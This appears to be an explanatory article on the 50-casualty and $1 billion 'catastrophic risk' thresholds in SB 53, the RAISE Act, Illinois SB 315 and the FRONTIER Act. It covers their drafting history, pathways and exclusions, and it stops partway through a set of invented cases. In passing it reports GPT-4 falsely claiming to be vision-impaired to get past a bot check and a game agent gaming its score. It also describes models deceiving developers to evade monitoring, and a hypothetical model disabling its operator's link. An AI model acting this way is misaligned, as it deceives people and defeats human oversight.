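# Whether fifty deaths or a billion dollars amounts to an AI catastrophe

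## What do the fifty-casualty and billion-dollar thresholds say?

Several American laws and bills on advanced artificial intelligence require developers to guard against "catastrophic risk". They define it, in nearly the same words, as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The laws apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that companies train with the most computing power.

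California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It was milder than SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed.

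SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, follow the plan, and tell the state about serious incidents. It does not forbid anyone to build or release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which dangers a company has to address in its plan, and SB 53 does not require it to discuss any others.

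### The definition, phrase by phrase

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the definition, which begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". The legislature didn't define either adjective, and neither one fixes a probability. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision.

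Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that its new model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. The casualty threshold applies to the size of the harm if it happens, and 10,000 deaths is far above 50. The definition does not use the expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the toll, or ten. Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "material" remains open. The developer makes the first judgement, because SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own tests for whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

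The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so a danger can count before any customer has used it. For example, the danger could come from the company's internal use of the model or from theft of its stored weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work).

The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the only cause, or even the main one. If a terrorist used a model to get past one difficult step in making a weapon, the terrorist would still be responsible for the attack, but the model could have contributed materially to it. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a side-by-side table from the Future of Privacy Forum, shows that New York's legislature had earlier written a narrower test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the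 developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in it. New York dropped both requirements when it adopted California's wording.

The casualty threshold is "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so exactly 50 deaths with no serious injuries would not meet it. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries would be enough. The definition has no geographical limit, so the victims may be anywhere in the world. The codified definitions on Counsel Stack, an online legal library, do not include "serious injury". Other parts of SB 53 refer to "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury". A lawyer could argue from this contrast that "serious injury" also covers grave psychological harm, but the text does not settle the point.

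The damage threshold is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Property may be tangible or intangible, which appears to include destroyed data as well as burnt buildings. The legislature expressly excluded only losses in the value of equity. If an AI-driven attack cut a company's market value by $20 billion and did $300 million of damage to its equipment, only the $300 million would count. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill. The text does not specify whether lost sales or hospital bills count as loss of property, though they are a large part of the cost of some disasters.

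SB 53 does not adjust the billion-dollar threshold for inflation, so it will slowly fall in real terms. At 3 percent inflation a year, it would be worth about $744 million in 2025 money by 2035. Under the law, the state's Department of Technology reviews each year the definitions that determine which models and developers are covered, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Both thresholds will therefore stay the same until the legislature changes them.

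Either threshold is enough on its own, and the two cannot be combined. An incident with 45 serious injuries and $900 million in damage meets neither.

All of the harm must arise from a "single incident", another undefined phrase. Suppose that unsupervised AI agents steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year, $2 billion in all. If the thefts form one coordinated campaign, California's attorney general could plausibly call them one incident. If they are 100,000 unrelated failures, each is a separate $20,000 incident, far below the threshold. A long delay between cause and harm seems less of an obstacle. An engineered disease might take months to kill its victims, but all the deaths would result from one release.

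Finally, the model must have done one of three things in the incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm caused in any other way, however large.

### Two common misreadings

People often quote the casualty threshold as a number of deaths, omitting serious injuries. Gluck gives the correct wording but shortens it to "50+ deaths" in the commentary beside it. In 2025, when the draft figure was still 100, a staff analysis for a California State Assembly committee also described catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* leaves out death instead, giving the threshold as serious injury to more than 50 people.

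Explosions, toxic leaks and train crashes often injure several times as many people as they kill, so an incident can cross the 50-casualty threshold with few deaths or none. Reading the threshold as 50 deaths makes it seem much higher than it is.

A developer's duties arise from catastrophic risk, which is the possibility of harm on this scale, so it is also a misreading to think that the harm must occur before the law applies. A large developer has to publish its plan for such risks, and summarise its assessment of them by the time it releases a new model, even if none of its models has ever hurt anyone. The figures work somewhat like the design earthquake in a building code, which engineers use to decide how strong a hospital must be before any earthquake happens.

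SB 53 separately defines a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report after it happens. There are four kinds, and only one is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Two others require just a single death or bodily injury, resulting either from someone stealing or tampering with a frontier model's weights or from loss of control of the model. The fourth requires no casualty. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The two figures still apply indirectly here, because a developer needs the definition of catastrophic risk to judge whether that risk has increased.

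### Who the laws cover

A model counts as a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to do that much work. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour). The model must also be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general use, and adaptable to many tasks. The law would not cover a specialised system for predicting the weather, whatever its size.

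Any person or company that trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models, but only the large ones must publish a plan for catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk is the same for both groups.

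These tests are only proxies for danger. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. One part of SB 53, the whistleblower chapter, covers more models. It repeats the definition of catastrophic risk with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", and so protects certain safety employees of a frontier developer who report dangers from the company's smaller models.

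New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue tests. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities there when they do academic research. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* concludes that a developer covered by the California or New York law will almost certainly be covered by the Illinois one if it has a frontier model in development or operation in Illinois.

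### Which laws and bills use the figures

Some summaries of New York's law still describe an older version. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from July 2026, gives New York a threshold of 100 people, which comes from the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed that text and substituted California's definition, with "more than fifty people". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to an official note in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

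Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent safety audits. The definition of catastrophic risk in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, matches California's phrase for phrase. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted definition as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

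The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would put the same figures into law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Casualty threshold | Damage threshold | Test for a "large" developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people | More than $1 billion | More than $500 million revenue in the previous year |
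| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits due from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill, not law | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, in the official summary | $1 billion or more, in the official summary | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |

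Taken literally, the summary's "50+" would include an incident with exactly 50 casualties, which the state laws exclude, but it is probably shorthand. The federal bill's test for large developers differs more from the state laws because it depends mainly on spending. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under any of the three state laws. The bill also has a "very large" tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

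The bill would also give the figures more weight in two ways. It would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk, and its sponsor's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind it is meant to block. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which now determine what a company must write about, would then help determine when the government could suspend or restrict its model.

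The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, endorses mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Industry critics say the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are too low to define "catastrophic", because they match the scale of an ordinary accident. Safety advocates say the thresholds leave grave dangers outside the law.

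## How did lawmakers arrive at these figures?

No one who wrote these laws seems to have publicly explained why the thresholds are 50 casualties and $1 billion. California's SB 53 started with 100 casualties and $1 billion. Its drafters cut the casualty threshold to 50 in September 2025, eight days before the final vote, and kept the dollar threshold. New York, Illinois and the sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act then followed California.

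| Date | Bill | Casualty threshold | Damage threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (vetoed) | SB 1047, California | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| March 27, 2025 | SB 53, as a whistleblower bill | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion |
| June 2025 (passed) | RAISE Act, New York, first version | 100 people or more | At least $1 billion |
| July 8, 2025 | SB 53, as a transparency bill | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion |
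| September 5, 2025 | SB 53, last amendments | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| March 27, 2026 (signed) | RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| July 2026 | SB 315, Illinois (signed) | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, federal bill | 50 people or more, in the official summary | $1 billion or more, in the official summary |

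### From "mass casualties" to a hundred people

SB 1047 had no casualty figure. State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, built the bill around the term "critical harm". For a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, critical harm meant mass casualties. For a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a serious crime by a largely unsupervised model, it meant either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not define "mass casualties". Emergency doctors normally use the phrase when more people are injured than local services can treat at once, which could be a dozen in a rural county and several hundred in Los Angeles. If Newsom had signed the bill, a court might have had to decide how many casualties were enough.

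Much of the argument over SB 1047 concerned which models it would cover. Kagan, who defended the bill, said in Transformer's *Wiener* that it required tests for an "extraordinarily narrow subset of extreme risks", and stressed how few companies would have to run them. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi thought the most damaging amendment was one that narrowed the bill's coverage. The amended bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, while the earlier text had also covered models of similar ability that took less computing power.

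In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not object to the $500 million threshold, so the veto doesn't explain why Wiener's next bill doubled it.

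That next bill was SB 53. In March 2025 it was a small bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) reviewed the March 27 version, which protected employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". The committee's staff argued at some length that employees can spot dangers that regulators lack the expertise to see, but they stated the two figures twice without commenting on either. Nobody had much reason to press the staff about the figures, since the committee had received no timely opposition to the bill. The committee passed it 13–0 (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025).

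A fixed number suits a whistleblower rule. The bill protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe their company's work posed a critical risk, and an engineer can judge "more than 100 people" more easily than "mass casualties". That may be why the number entered the bill at this point, but this is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why lawmakers chose 100.

By July 8 the bill had grown into a transparency law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed that version and gave the same two figures, 100 and $1 billion, now under the name "catastrophic risk". The figures had determined when an employee could safely speak up, and they now also determined what a company had to plan for. The drafters kept both figures but changed much of the text around them. For example, a developer now needed only to "materially contribute" to the harm, where the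 March text had required that its activity "result in" the harm.

New York's legislators were working on the RAISE Act in the same months. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, and both houses passed it in June, with a threshold of 100 or more people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage. California's threshold differed only in requiring more than 100 casualties. Both bills measured damage to "rights in money or property", an unusual phrase that suggests the drafters shared text or worked from a common model. It is unclear which state had the figures first. At the time, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* described the bills as similar but contrasted how they determined which developers to cover. New York's bill required at least $100 million in training costs, while California's had no such test.

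### A hundred becomes fifty

California's bill kept the figure of 100 until September 5, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) took up the bill on August 20 and released it on August 29 with one weakening amendment. A much larger set of amendments followed a week later, with dozens of additions and deletions, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. One of these changes replaced 100 with 50. The Senate gave final approval on September 13.

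Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the paper that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener also talked to TechNet, a technology trade group. This list includes nearly everyone with an interest in the bill, but it doesn't show who wanted the 50-death threshold. When the paper asked Wiener's staff who had made particular edits and why, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer. Wiener, interviewed on September 17, could not recall many of the details.

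Industry groups are less likely than others to have sought the change from 100 deaths to 50. A lower threshold widens the law because more risks count as catastrophic, and these groups had asked for the opposite. In the transcript of the July 16 hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce wants the definition of catastrophic risk "simplified and narrowed". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later listed thirteen ways in which the drafters had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including a tenfold cut in the maximum fine and the removal of independent audits. The list omits the change from 100 to 50, which is consistent with that change not being a concession to opponents.

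The best clue is a remark that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that committee, made to Wiener at a hearing. She said that both of them, being Jewish, believed every life to be sacred, and added, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred? That seems like a lot." She suggested that they continue the conversation. Halving the number would have been a natural way to meet her objection, and Wiener needed her committee's goodwill. San Francisco Public Press reports the exchange next to the amendment but does not claim that one led to the other.

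The September amendments made the casualty threshold easier to meet but the damage threshold harder to meet, although the damage figure stayed the same. In July, the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text kept only the single incident. The July wording would more easily have covered a long campaign of small thefts by AI agents. The drafters also replaced "rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property" and excluded falls in the value of shares.

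The committee had less than a week with these changes before it heard the bill again, and its analysis shows signs of haste. The staff used the new property wording when they summarized the bill's provisions. Several pages later, they repeated the definition with the new figure of 50 but kept July's phrase about rights in money or property.

At the September 11 hearing, each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each. Wiener went through the recent amendments, including the revenue test, the fines and the confidential reports on internal use. In CalMatters' transcript, neither he nor anyone else mentions the casualty figure. Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, came nearest when she asked what the worst scenario was. Wiener spoke of weapons of mass destruction and of models that make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid. Such disasters would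 probably exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion, and most would exceed 100 casualties as well, so legislators who had them in mind had little reason to argue over whether 50 or 100 was the right number. The committee passed the bill 12–1.

### The reasons on record

Mebust came closest to explaining the figures. He told San Francisco Public Press that officials had to make AI companies understand the consequences of large-scale safety events, and said, "We had to pick a number."

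This is a fair reason to have some figure. If a law leaves "mass casualties" undefined, companies have little idea what to plan for. Any number will be somewhat arbitrary at the edge, as a speed limit is, but legislators setting a speed limit can compare crash data from roads with different limits. Mebust pointed to no comparable evidence for choosing 50 over 100, or 100 over 1,000.

Supporters of SB 53 often credited its contents to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy organisation that co-sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.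 He said these amendments brought the text closer to the group's recommendations.

The group is an unlikely source for the figures, however, because it published its final report on June 17, 2025, and SB 53 had contained the 100 and $1 billion thresholds since at least March. The Assembly committee's staff do introduce the definition of catastrophic risk with a passage from the report advising lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The staff then explain that a frontier model might guide an amateur through work that once required an expert. This explanation supports the listed pathways, but it doesn't help in choosing a number, because it applies equally to an attack that kills 40 people and one that kills 4,000.

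The group did think carefully about other numbers, the thresholds that determine which developers a law covers. It warned against relying on a single threshold and urged lawmakers to include a way to update specific values as the technology changed. The drafters took up this advice. The July version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" and listed five factors to weigh, including thresholds in federal and international rules and whether outsiders could verify that a company had crossed the threshold. The final version instead had the Department of Technology recommend changes. Neither version extended the procedure to the casualty and damage figures.

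The drafters may have originally derived one threshold from the other by putting a price on a casualty, but the current figures don't fit that explanation. In March 2025, the thresholds were $1 billion and 100 people, or $10 million per person. That is close to the value of a statistical life that federal agencies use when they weigh the cost of preventing one expected death, although the 100 could include people who were injured and survived. The drafters later halved the casualty threshold but left the damage threshold at $1 billion, so the ratio is now $20 million per casualty. To keep the original ratio, they would have had to cut the damage threshold to $500 million, the figure in SB 1047.

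The drafters don't seem to have borrowed from industry either. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who testified for the bill in July, cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, as evidence that models would soon be able to cause "severe harm". The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This much higher standard was available from one of the companies the drafters meant to regulate, but they did not use it, and nobody at the hearing asked about the difference.

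The main remaining explanation is that round numbers are appealing. A billion dollars was already a familiar threshold for a major disaster in the United States, where government scientists had for years counted the weather disasters that cost at least that much. Nobody mentioned that count at either Assembly hearing, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

### How the other laws came to match

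In the summer of 2025, California's bill and New York's had nearly the same thresholds, at 100 casualties and $1 billion. The September amendment then lowered California's casualty figure to 50, so a wish for uniform rules cannot explain the change.

The same wish explains New York's figure well. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass changes agreed with her office. She presented the result as building on California's framework and giving the leading technology states a common benchmark. The March 2026 amendment adopted California's definition, including the figure of 50. This made New York's law stricter on this one point, but the amendment loosened it elsewhere, for instance by dropping a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

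Uniform thresholds would be practical because the laws all apply to the same few companies. San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that SB 53 would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If each state set different thresholds, a company would have to assess its models against several definitions of catastrophe or adopt the lowest figures everywhere. Lobbyists were already comparing the two states' bills. At the July hearing, Daylami argued against independent audits in SB 53 by pointing out that New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act without them. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state rules.

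California's law gives anyone drafting a federal rule to sit alongside it a reason to keep its figures. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of California's own incident-reporting rules, but the Assembly committee's staff explain that the federal standard must be equivalent or stricter. A federal law with a threshold of, say, 1,000 casualties would cover fewer risks and might fail that test. Representative Trahan, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has less need to worry about the test because the bill would override the state laws. Her office nevertheless used the figures that companies were already working with, and its summary of the bill lists them without giving a reason.

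Illinois legislators departed from California's text by adding independent audits, which California had dropped under pressure, but they kept the definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. They may have thought 50 casualties and $1 billion were about right, or they may never have discussed the figures. Either way, the use of the same figures by three states and a federal bill is weak evidence that they are sound, because the 50 comes from a single round of late amendments in Sacramento and the $1 billion from a whistleblower bill that hardly anyone opposed.

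## Which kinds of harm count towards the figures?

Under SB 53, casualties and damage count towards the figures only if they result from an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The bills differ much more in these pathways than in their figures. Several of the pathways' key terms are undefined, so the easiest way to see what the pathways cover is to apply them to particular cases.

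### The three pathways in SB 53

The weapons pathway covers both creating and releasing a weapon. A model would therefore qualify even if it only explained how to spread a toxin that the attacker had obtained elsewhere. Conventional weapons are not on the list. If a model helped someone design a truck bomb that killed 200 people, the toll would be four times the casualty threshold, but SB 53 would not require the developer to plan for that danger.

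The full text in AGORA's archive does not define "expert-level". It could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that lets a beginner do an expert's work. Gluck called the phrase a lower bar than the wording of New York's first bill, but later described it in a chart as "a relatively high standard". Both descriptions could be right, but neither would help a developer decide whether advice at the level of a good chemistry student counts as expert-level.

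The pathway for unsupervised conduct has two conditions. The model must act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens the first condition to "autonomous". If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack that blacked out a city, the attack would not count under this pathway, because humans supervised it throughout. If a person instead gave the model one instruction and left it alone for a week, the attack would probably count because nobody supervised it, but a developer could argue that the instruction was a meaningful human intervention.

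The four crimes all depend on a state of mind. Murder, for example, requires malice, and theft normally requires an intent to keep what one takes. Under SB 53, the test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had done the same thing, so a court need not decide whether a model can intend anything. But it would still have to decide what that human knew and wanted. SB 53 also cites no criminal code, so it is uncertain which jurisdiction's definition of assault would apply to an incident abroad.

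Gluck's charts shorten this part of the definition to conduct that would "constitute a crime", which makes it sound much broader than it is. Manslaughter and arson, for example, are not on the list. If an unsupervised model used drones to burn down $2 billion worth of empty warehouses, the damage would be well above the threshold, but the act would not be theft, extortion or, on an ordinary reading, a cyberattack.

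The arson would count if the model had first evaded its operator's control. The evasion pathway doesn't require a weapon, a crime or a lack of supervision, so it may cover the widest range of harm. How much it covers depends on what "evading" means, which SB 53 doesn't define.

The September staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and hitting other boats. It treats this as a mismatch between instructions and intentions. It discusses evasion separately, as something "beyond malfunctions". One example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which in a test told a hired worker that it was a vision-impaired human so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. On this usage, a model evades control when it gets around a restriction, not when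 it merely makes a mistake. California courts sometimes consult such analyses when a law is unclear, but they don't have to follow them.

### The exclusions

Some harm does not count even if it comes through a listed pathway. The most important exclusion is for information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

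It is unclear how similar the public source has to be. The committee's staff describe a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students, within an hour, got chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens. The chatbots also explained how to make them and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Much of this was presumably already available in scientific papers and on company websites. If the exclusion covers a model that finds such facts, combines them and explains them to a beginner, it removes a large part of the weapons pathway. The text also supports a narrower reading, in which tailored instructions are not "substantially similar" to a collection of papers, and that reading fits the purpose of the law better.

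SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces used a frontier model in a lawful strike that killed 200 people, the deaths would not count. This exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, but this adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution. According to the committee's staff, drafters added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and falls in share value to address opponents' concerns.

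### How the lists differ between bills

| Bill | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Other crimes by a model | Evading control | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Only on critical infrastructure; includes giving precise instructions | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Not listed | Grave harms of comparable severity |
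| RAISE Act, first version | Same as SB 1047 | Only if they qualify as crimes by a model | Same range of crimes, with no meaningful human intervention | Not listed | None |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Expert-level help with the same weapons | Conducting or assisting | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Listed | None |
| SB 53, final version | Expert-level help with the same weapons | No meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Listed | None |
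| FRONTIER Act | Help that is not publicly available, with cyber weapons added | No meaningful human oversight | Same four crimes as SB 53 | Listed | None |

The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law have no rows of their own because they copy the final SB 53.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had the broadest list. The version that lawmakers sent to Newsom covered crimes of recklessness and gross negligence as well as deliberate ones, so manslaughter and arson could qualify. The model could be under some human oversight, as long as it was "limited", so a model that someone checked once a day would be included. The bill also covered attacks on critical infrastructure by a human hacker using a model's precise instructions.

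SB 1047 ended its list with a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, which limited the size of the harm but hardly limited its kind. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed, had a similar clause for "other comparably severe threats". The argument for such a clause is that legislators can't foresee every way a new technology might kill people, and the argument against it is that developers can't tell in advance what it covers. Commenters on *Guide to SB 1047*, a LessWrong forum post, disagreed about how judges would interpret the clause. One thought judges could easily read it in whatever way was politically convenient. Another was confident that they would keep to the text, and offered to bet on it.

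The uncertainty mattered more in SB 1047 than it would have in SB 53. SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer that misjudged the catch-all could have broken the law by releasing its product. SB 53 omits the catch-all, even though including it would mainly have meant that developers had more dangers to write about.

The earlier draft of SB 1047 also counted a model's capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to such a model. The final version replaced this test with an exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and SB 53 has a similar exclusion.

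New York's first bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted harm only if it involved a weapon or a crime by a model. Developers had to test whether a model could evade control, but harm from a model that did so had to meet the same condition to count. If a human attacker used a model to cause harm, the developer's activities counted as a cause only if, among other conditions, a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented the harm. An earlier State Senate print of the bill applied to models acting with "limited human intervention", but legislators changed this to "no meaningful human intervention" before passing it.

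California's drafters narrowed SB 53 in the same way. In the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the list of ways to reach the casualty threshold included helping with a cyberattack, whether or not a human was in charge, and any "serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson and kidnapping. Both items were gone by September. The amendments that cut the threshold from 100 to 50 also shortened that list, and the law did not become stricter overall.

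The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count some harms that the state laws leave out. It uses the same thresholds as those laws, "more than 50 people" and more than $1 billion, so the "50+" in the official summary was only shorthand. But the bill adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons pathway, which would cover a model that helped a human hacker build one. It doesn't define the term.

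It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is "not publicly available". This widens the pathway, because a simple but unpublished tip would qualify. The change may also narrow the pathway, because a model that patiently taught someone a published method might be giving expert-level help using only public information.

### Five invented cases

Suppose that each of these cases involves a frontier model whose developer could have foreseen the risk. The remaining questions are whether the harm crosses a threshold in a single incident, whether it came through a listed pathway and whether an exclusion applies.

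In the first case, a general-purpose model drives a double-decker bus, misreads a warning sign and takes it off a closed bridge, killing 60 people, which meets the casualty threshold. There is no weapon, so the crash would have to qualify as unsupervised conduct or evasion. The model had no human supervisor, but a human driver who made the same mistake would be guilty of manslaughter at worst, not murder or assault, and manslaughter is not on the list. The model also did not evade anyone's control, since it was trying to follow its route. The crash is therefore not a catastrophic risk that has come about.

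All 60 deaths would have counted if a remote operator had ordered the bus to stop and the model had disabled the link to keep to its timetable, because the model would then have evaded its user's control. Even the original crash might have counted under SB 1047, if the driving was bad enough to be gross negligence and a court accepted 60 deaths as "mass casualties".

The developer may have to report the crash in any case. Loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident if it causes even one death. The committee's staff describe loss of control as models operating in harmful ways "without the direct control of a human overseer", which fits a driverless bus. SB 53 uses "evading the control" in one definition and "loss of control" in the other, with no explanation of whether the meanings differ. If they do, a developer might have to report a crash that it never had to plan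 for. SB 53 would not apply if the bus ran on a specialised driving system instead of a general-purpose model.

In the second case, 40 hospitals use a model to recommend drug doses. A faulty update makes it confuse two units of measurement, and 80 patients die over three weeks before anyone notices the error. These deaths may or may not count as a "single incident". They have one cause, the update, but they also look like 80 separate medical errors in different places. If they count as one incident, they meet the casualty threshold.

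The pathways exclude the dosing error anyway. Doctors approved the doses, which may amount to meaningful oversight, though perhaps not if they approved hundreds a day without looking. Even with no doctor involved, an unintentional mistake about units would be neither murder nor assault, and the model did not evade control.

This gap is surprising because the committee's staff warned of a very similar risk, that if healthcare and finance widely used the same few models, a flaw in one could cause failures across the whole sector. The legislature's findings also name malfunctions as a source of catastrophic risk, and another clause requires courts to interpret SB 53 liberally. A lawyer could use both to argue for a broad reading of "evading". However, the findings' only example of a malfunction is loss of control, and it would be a stretch to call a unit error an evasion. SB 1047's catch-all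 would have fit this kind of error better.

In the third case, a man uses a model to solve a problem in making a nerve agent, then releases the agent in a shopping centre, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 30. The case meets the weapons pathway if the model gave him expert-level help that he could not have found in similar form elsewhere. But the attack causes only 42 casualties, so it doesn't count. It would count if nine more people were seriously injured, bringing the total to 51.

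Catastrophic risk concerns what could happen, so the developer should have considered this danger before the attack. A model that can help with a nerve agent could foreseeably contribute to an attack on a crowded station as well as to one that kills 12, so the developer's plan would have to address that kind of help.

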